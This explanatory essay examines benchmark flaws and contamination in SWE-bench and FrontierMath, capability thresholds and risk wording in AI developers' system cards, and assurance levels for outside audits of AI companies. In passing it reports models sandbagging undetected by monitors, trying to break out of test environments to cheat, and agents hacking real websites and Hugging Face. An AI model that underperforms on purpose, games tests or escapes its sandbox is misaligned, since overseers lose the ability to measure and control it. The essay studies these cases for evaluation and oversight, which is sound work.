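Tasks like this made models look weaker than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators tried to remove them. They had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in Verified came from the remainder. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 16% on the original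 set and 33.2% on Verified.

The developers looked mainly for tasks that were unfair to the model. They had no separate rating for tests that were too easy to pass, although they could mention this in a comment box. They also couldn't check whether a model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI warned at launch that this was likely, because the fixes were public. Fewer than 10% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

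### What readers took the name to mean

SWE-bench's website said the reviewers had ensured that the tests "are correct", which is more than the ratings supported, since a task with minor faults (a rating of 1) could stay in the set. Dataconomy (2024) described the tasks as "thoroughly reviewed and validated", and Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified*, a university leaderboard, calls them "verified by software engineers". None of these descriptions mentions that a model may have seen the answers.

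Specialists relied on the screening too. In an early review, Epoch AI was "confident" that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, mainly because three people had checked each one.

Developers publicised the score, and OpenAI also used it as one of several measures for deciding whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk for acting autonomously. There is much less evidence that it influenced investors. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centred AI, warns that claims based on benchmarks increasingly influence investment and regulation, but this general warning does not show that anyone invested because of a SWE-bench score.

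### The 2026 audit and the 84% ceiling

In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks were flawed.

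In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the described task. One task's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard tasks, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark is flawed:

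138 × 59.4% ≈ 82 flawed tasks

82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16% of the whole set

If the tests for those 82 tasks rejected every correct solution, a model working only from the description and the code could solve at most the other 418 tasks, a score of about 84%.

According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. That is about 470 of the 500 tasks. Even if the model solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed.

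That would be strong evidence of memorised answers if those tasks were impossible without them. OpenAI says in its summary that the tests reject correct solutions, but in its detailed findings it calls the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", which is a weaker claim. A capable model might guess the name `get_annotation`, or fix all three bugs after reading about one. OpenAI's selection could also include tasks that o3 had solved in some of its 64 attempts, and the tests for those tasks clearly accept some solutions. OpenAI's own description therefore does not fully support the assumption behind the 84% ceiling. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's solutions for signs of memorisation and argued that it did not explain the improvement.

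A score below 84% doesn't show that a model solved the tasks honestly either. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, at a time when no model scored above 80.9%. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter, which the programmers added in a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 percentage points to a score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

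The LessWrong reader's method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons turned the jump from 80.8% to 93.9% into a rise from 6 to 34.4 hours. The reader had never published the method, because without a known ceiling the results "could really be anything".

### Had the models seen the answers?

OpenAI also tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the tasks. It gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question each model for up to 15 turns, while a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that the models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

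This shows that exposure happened, but not how many points it added. Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench, rejects the idea that public data makes such benchmarks invalid, pointing out that models scored close to 0% at first although the answers were already public (Press, 2026). His argument counts against the claim that exposure alone produces high scores, but it is less convincing for later models, which may remember more of their training data and may have read years of discussion about the benchmark.

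### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* as a test of realistic, complex business software, with 1,865 problems. The 731 public problems cover several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to the new test (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI advised engineering managers to use the results to plan where to deploy AI, while keeping people to review the work.

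Objections came within a day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another LessWrong post, reported an AI-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. In many of them, the tests barely checked whether the model had done what the task asked. In one task, the software had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". Its programmers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept their old test, so a model that wrote correct code would fail.

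OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

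By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The calculation used for Verified also gives a ceiling here if the tasks whose main fault was leniency are excluded.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks with tests that were mainly too lenient | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Highest honest score if the other broken tasks were impossible | 76.7% | 75.3% |

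The best model scored above both ceilings, so it must have passed some tasks with supposedly unfair tests, either by guessing well or through prior knowledge. Lenient tests raise scores by letting a model pass with an incomplete solution. A single "broken" percentage combines faults that lower scores with faults that raise them, so nobody can use it to correct a published score.

### How far to trust OpenAI's audits

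Nobody outside OpenAI has checked either audit. OpenAI helped to create Verified, and it sells models that compete on these tests. Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of its history, which gave OpenAI a reason to want the benchmark dropped. But the audit of Verified also showed that OpenAI's own screening had failed, and the company later withdrew its advice about Pro, so self-interest does not obviously explain the audits.

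The claim about Pro has some outside support. A commenter on the LessWrong post reported auditing the entire set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The closest outside evidence on Verified suggests fewer flaws. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three of the Python projects reviewed solutions that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a failed solution on only 1 of 27 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 0.1% to 19%, which is hard to reconcile with flaws in more than half of the hard tasks. However, the two reviews applied different standards. A maintainer may reject working code because it is badly written, while OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests and description were fair. METR's result is a reason to treat the 16% figure with caution, but 27 tasks are too few to overturn it.

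### Marking or repairing a published benchmark

By September 2026, Epoch AI had labeled the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* doesn't define the word, and still gives the old estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks contain errors. Readers can't tell whether Epoch objects to the tests, the leaked answers or both.

Epoch AI did much more for FrontierMath, its own set of very hard mathematics problems, which OpenAI funded. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch reported uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow.

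The corrected set came out a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135, removed 12, listed the changes and kept the old version available, so readers could see that a score had changed because the test had, and researchers could still examine earlier results. Because of the warning in May, readers could learn that the scores were unreliable before the repair was finished.

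If the later audits are right, both of Epoch's early estimates were too low. Its 10% for FrontierMath was meant to allow for undiscovered errors, but the true rate was four times higher. Estimating an error rate from the faults that users happen to report, or from trust in an earlier screening, is a poor substitute for a thorough search.

### What a score can support

Even if every test were corrected, readers would still need to know what a high score means. This is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score. Stanford HAI's guide advises policymakers to establish what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes things one can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. An arithmetic test can support the claim that a model works as a calculator,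 but it provides little evidence about whether the model is intelligent.

The same questions can be put to a model that scores 80% on Verified.

| Claim | Support from the score |
|---|---|
| Its code passed the tests on 80% of these tasks | Direct, for the test setup used |
| It can fix most small bugs in Python projects it has never seen | Partial, since it may have seen these fixes in training |
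| Project maintainers would accept 80% of its fixes | Contradicted by METR's study |
| It can do a software engineer's job | Very little, since the tasks are short and come with a written description |

METR tested the third claim directly. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Some solutions had poor code style, some broke other features, and some passed the tests without solving the problem.

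Maintainers also disagree with each other, so METR had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate became 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

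METR does not take this as proof that the models lack the ability, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a solution after review. The newest model in the study dated from 2025, and later ones may do better. The result is still far more useful than the test score to a manager deciding how much review AI-written code needs.

### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models?

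Defenders of imperfect benchmarks often say that these can still show which model is better. METR accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, and FrontierMath provides some evidence for this. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that corrections to the benchmark raised all models' scores but left their rankings mostly unchanged.

This works if the flaws affect every model alike. If no model can pass the 82 flawed tasks in Verified, every score falls and the order stays the same. It fails if one model was trained on more of the answers than another. Suppose model A solves 90% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, for a score of 75.2%. Model B solves 84% of the sound tasks but has memorized the answers to half of the flawed ones. It ranks first with 78.4%, although it is worse at programming.

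Differences in the test setup can also reverse a ranking. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one program for reading files and running code, and 28.3% with another. When Epoch upgraded its setup in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default. A ranking that combines scores from different companies' setups may partly reflect differences between those setups.

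Small gaps between the leaders mean little even when the setup is the same. At a score of 80% on 500 tasks, chance in the choice of tasks alone gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence, even when both models attempted the same tasks. This problem is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, according to Engineer's Codex's *What Actually Keeps an AI Benchmark Useful?*

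Even a reliable ranking may measure the wrong thing. In METR's sample of 95 tasks, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. A company that has to maintain the code for years might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4 despite its slightly lower score.

Ranking is also of limited help in judging risk, one of OpenAI's original uses for Verified. To decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, a developer needs to know how capable it is, not just that it beats last year's model. Unfair tests could lead the developer to underestimate the model, while memorised answers and lenient tests could lead the developer to overestimate it. Nobody has measured these errors well enough to know which is larger.

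## Capability thresholds in AI developers' system cards

Before releasing a model, an AI developer has to decide whether it is dangerous. The large AI companies do this with thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, safeguards and risks. The card also reports whether the company has judged the model to have reached a threshold, often using labels such as "High", "Critical" or "CB-1".

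### How test results become a label

A capability threshold describes what a model could help people do outside the laboratory. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

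Developers cannot directly test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so they instead use written questions, simulated tasks, and sessions in which experts try to misuse the model and then rate how much it helped. Someone then has to judge what the results show together. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

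A risk rating depends on both the model's capabilities and the strength of the developer's safeguards, such as classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), so it can change while the model stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's periodic review of all its models, notes that the risk rating for known weapons got worse after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

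| Threshold | Finding in September 2026 | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra reaches it | Released the model with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 treated as reaching it | Applied classifiers and controlled who could get exemptions |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Claude Mythos 5.1 does not reach it | Restricted some biology research abilities anyway |

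Readers cannot reliably infer from a capability label or risk rating whether a developer will release a model. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it was Critical. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risks of Mythos Preview as low but withheld the model from the general public in April 2026, and stated that its policy had not required it to do so.

A label also doesn't show how close a result was to the threshold. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, based on results that marginally crossed the threshold. Readers who saw only the rating couldn't tell whether the model had barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it.

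### The missing step in a biology finding

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compared the conclusions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew about their models with the test results they published. His clearest example is OpenAI's finding on biological weapons for its o3 model. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI gave o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.
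2. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was nearing saturation. On the other three it matched or substantially outperformed human experts.
3. **Missing:** why a model with these scores could not yet give a novice meaningful help, and what scores would show that it could.
4. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices such help, and so still below the High threshold.

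The scores seem to suggest that the model is dangerous. OpenAI may have had a good reason to discount them, since a novice also needs laboratory skills that a written test can't measure. But if expert-level answers don't show that a model is dangerous, it is hard to see what result on these tests would.

Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at the other companies. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help users through the hardest stages of making a weapon. A model that helped nine times out of ten would fit that description. Anthropic gave cut-offs for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs meant or which ones the decision depended on.

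*Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the STREAM reporting framework and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

### The same kind of finding a year later

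Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives readers more information by stating the score Anthropic would consider notable on each automated test relevant to CB-1. (Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards.)

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
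| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

This answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, because readers can see which marks the model reached. But a notable score is different from the threshold, and scoring 0.81 instead of 0.79 makes little difference to whether a science graduate could build a weapon. Anthropic also doubts the DNA test, because its automatic scoring can accept designs that would not work and reject some that might, and plans to stop using the test.

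The card describes the CB-1 result with three degrees of certainty. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities. In the main findings, it calls the question difficult and explains that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. After the test results, it concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. People who read only the summary get the firmest version. This probably does little harm, because Anthropic applies the CB-1 safeguards in any case. It also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

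The CB-2 finding needs better evidence because Anthropic is claiming that the model lacks an ability. Biology experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, and their median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4, the rating for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. These ratings depend heavily on the rater. Two chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0.

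Another exercise seems to support the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario.

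CB-2 concerns this replacement of scarce expertise. In its summary of the decision, Anthropic cites the model's weak original ideas, poor judgement and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch, but doesn't explain how much weight it gave to the crop exercise. Five teams are too few to overturn the finding, and a plant-disease specialist is not necessarily a world-leading one. Still, readers have to trust that Anthropic weighed the evidence properly, as they had to trust OpenAI with o3.

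### "Treated as", "cannot rule out" and "meets"

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that in February of that year it had released the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. A developer that uses this phrase commits to the safeguards for that level without claiming that the model has that level of capability.

| Wording | What the developer claims about the model | What would prove the claim wrong |
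|---|---|---|
| "Treated as" High or CB-1 | Nothing definite | Nothing, though outsiders can check for the safeguards |
| "Cannot rule out" Critical | The evidence does not exclude this level | Evidence that does exclude it |
| "Meets" Critical | It can do what the definition describes | Good evidence that it can't |
| "Does not cross" CB-2 | It lacks the ability | One convincing demonstration |

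"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim, since it holds whether the chance is 5% or 90%. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) uses the phrase about Astra. OpenAI published the document on 7 August, the day after reaching that conclusion. A regulator would have learned more from the specific actions OpenAI announced than from the phrase. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

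OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the company now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

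OpenAI had much more direct evidence on Astra than on o3. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on this version, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

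There is still a gap between one browser plus one operating system and "many" critical systems. OpenAI's plain-language summary also makes the threshold sound easier to reach. It leaves out "all severity levels" and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". If OpenAI was generous in applying the label, the main result was extra safeguards, so the mistake would cost much less than wrongly clearing the model. (A "Critical" label also advertises a powerful product, so caution need not be the only motive.)

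The decision to release Astra depended on a separate judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past them at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers and monitoring to back up the refusals. Readers would need to know how well these safeguards work together before they could judge whether the risk is small enough.

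### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic also rates alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and contributes to a catastrophe. These are its overall ratings during 2026:

| Month | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
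| July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

The February rating comes from Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the April one from Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the July wording in *Claude Opus 5*.

The executive summary for Mythos 5.1 gives no probability for "low" or "very low", whereas the IPCC and American intelligence agencies publish a range for each of their likelihood words. Anthropic (2026) first printed "low" in the executive summary of the June card, then corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the main text. A reader could catch the mistake by comparing the two passages, but would struggle to catch it from the test results because the two ratings are hard to tell apart.

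The meaning of "catastrophe" varies too. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that its policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. For regulatory purposes, the term includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. A risk that is very low under the first definition could be much higher under the second.

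Anthropic partly based the July rating on an earlier one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated very low, and showed no new worrying traits. Relying on the earlier rating saves work, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its overall rating to "low". The September card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that in one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old tests after a similar incident at OpenAI. Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating. He thinks Anthropic's argument still supported "very low" and that the company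 chose "low" because it was less sure of that argument.

A loss of confidence can justify a higher rating even if nobody has found a more dangerous model. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. It then discovers that its monitoring missed something serious, and decides there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The new estimate is:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

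The estimated risk is now eleven times higher. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic has less confidence in its models or in its tests. Better tests would help if the tests are the problem, but they wouldn't make a badly behaved model safer.

### Why passing and failing a test carry different weight

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but when a model fails, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or instructions.

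In one published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. When another team, working on Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Stein-Perlman describes a smaller change by Google DeepMind, which recalculated a model's score on an AI research test to allow several attempts and so raised it from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

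A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is only weak evidence of safety if dangerous models often fail the test too. For almost any strong model, a developer can therefore easily defend the claim that it "cannot rule out" that the model crosses a capability threshold, but would find it hard to prove that the model "does not cross" it.

This asymmetry between successes and failures has limits. A success shows only that the model can do the task in the test, and a failure is more informative when the testers have advantages that an attacker lacks. Anthropic, for example, ran many of its biology tests on a version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards and that most attackers could not obtain. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse this way if testers are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, but they think current evaluations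 don't meet that condition. Testers would also lose much of their advantage over someone who stole the model itself.

They are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, since a model might deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform deliberately without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. It does make a poor score from such a capable model harder to interpret.

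Good behaviour in tests also needs cautious interpretation. OpenAI ran simulated tests in which its models could cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Even if a model made no attempts in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be about 3%, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

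### Judgement or fixed cut-offs

Until the third version of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic emphasised whether a given test could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous level of ability. The card for Mythos Preview explains that the model had saturated many of the most objective tests, which left Anthropic with noisier evidence, such as performance trends and reports from staff who used the model. Anthropic acknowledged that its conclusions increasingly depended on subjective judgement.

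Fixed cut-offs can also give silly results. In April, the definition of CB-2 referred to "significantly" helping people create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, many existing models already did this simply by making people more productive. It rejected that reading and said it would probably rewrite the definition. The September definition is about replacing scarce experts, so the two "not crossed" findings are based on somewhat different criteria.

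Persuasion tests show how much a model's classification can depend on judgement. In 2024 OpenAI gave GPT-4o a "medium" label on the basis of a marginal result. In September 2026 a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company classified the result as "inconclusive". It argued that the test looked saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had decided before the test how it would treat such a score.

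Mowshowitz worries about this kind of flexibility. He expects developers to reinterpret a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would still prefer them to keep to the original wording, because people under pressure to release a product are good at finding reasons why a result should not count. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so while a decision is pending.

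The reliability of expert judgement also depends on how it is collected. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five employees initially chose a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted those five, 15 of the 16 employees put the chance below 50%, and one had never answered the question directly.

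The survey can't support a claim that the risk is "very low", because an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. METR still agreed with the claim, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports of the model automating research after months of public use. But it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely (<1%)" to the survey or letting employees give any percentage.

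Anthropic now says it would change its mind about automated research if its pace of AI progress doubled for a sustained period and it could attribute the doubling to AI. This condition still leaves room for judgement. Mythos Preview improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic decided that factors other than AI were responsible.

### What developers can safely leave out

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of their evidence. OpenAI described Astra's attacks without naming the browser or operating system, and was reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers. Publishing the details first would have helped attackers. Anthropic removed passages from its April risk update that might aid misuse, and others that were commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason to withhold evidence when the public bears part of the risk.

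An outside reader with access can check some of these decisions. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text in its pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Companies could also tell other readers more without revealing dangerous material. Stein-Perlman asks them to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. For o3, for example, OpenAI could have stated the score, or the result of a trial with novices, that would have led it to classify the model as High.

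## Assurance levels for outside audits of AI companies

Outside auditors checking a developer's safety claims must rely on the models, documents and staff the developer makes available. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Two audits can therefore reach the same conclusion from very different evidence.

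In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state in their reports how confident they are in their conclusions. The levels extend the limited and reasonable assurance that financial auditors offer. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and would gain if companies adopted the levels.

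### What each level involves

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The outputs of several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' internal workings, samples of training logs, safety cases, decision records, and staff from several teams | $1 million or more |
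| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, its training data, internal messages about safety, and any process the auditor wants to examine | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of sites | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes some attempts at misuse, and asks key staff who is responsible for what. This can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor mostly relies on the company's own statements for the rest, so it can't rule out that staff ignore the written rules or that the company has a model it never mentioned.

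An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model under audit is the one customers use, and looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. The auditor also compares written policies with what staff say they do. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is trying to deceive it.

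An AAL-3 auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and tracks how it uses its computing power, which should expose any large training run the company hasn't disclosed. Most attempts at concealment would fail, but a company could still succeed by tampering with the monitoring or conspiring with others.

AAL-4 is meant to catch that too, using chips that can prove what they are running, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea for this level from arms control and think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion could still work.

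"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, so auditors then had no practical way to rule out deception by a determined company.

The levels describe what an auditor did and could see, but nobody has measured how often auditors at each level wrongly clear a company. Good access also doesn't guarantee good work. QinetiQ, for example, signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the two often disagreed, readers would know that the audits were less reliable than the level implied, although two auditors can agree and both be wrong.

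### When a true finding misleads

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as enough to judge the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, but never examine the version the company's researchers use, which lacks those refusals and can run code on the internal network. A reader would make an abstraction error by concluding from this audit that the company has its cyber risks under control.

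The mistake can be large. Imagine that the chatbot has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious incident this year, and three internal systems have a 2% chance each. If the risks are independent:

chance of at least one incident = 1 − 0.999 × 0.98³ ≈ 6%

The company's risk is about sixty times the risk of the system the auditor examined.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Even in a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products, the auditors would have had no reason to examine those agents.

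Abstraction errors can arise in other ways. A company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside software that lets it carry out long chains of actions. Or a company may protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so a thief could copy it and run it without the filters.

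Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and how they make decisions. A report on a single system should list the assumptions behind treating that system as representative of the company. It should also name the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the auditor should downgrade the conclusions when those conditions change. The field hasn't yet agreed on how large a change must be to require a downgrade.

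### Strong evidence and good news

An assurance level describes the evidence for a finding, which may be good or bad for the company.

| | Favourable finding | Unfavourable finding |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing turned up no serious problem | Even a brief check turned up a serious problem |
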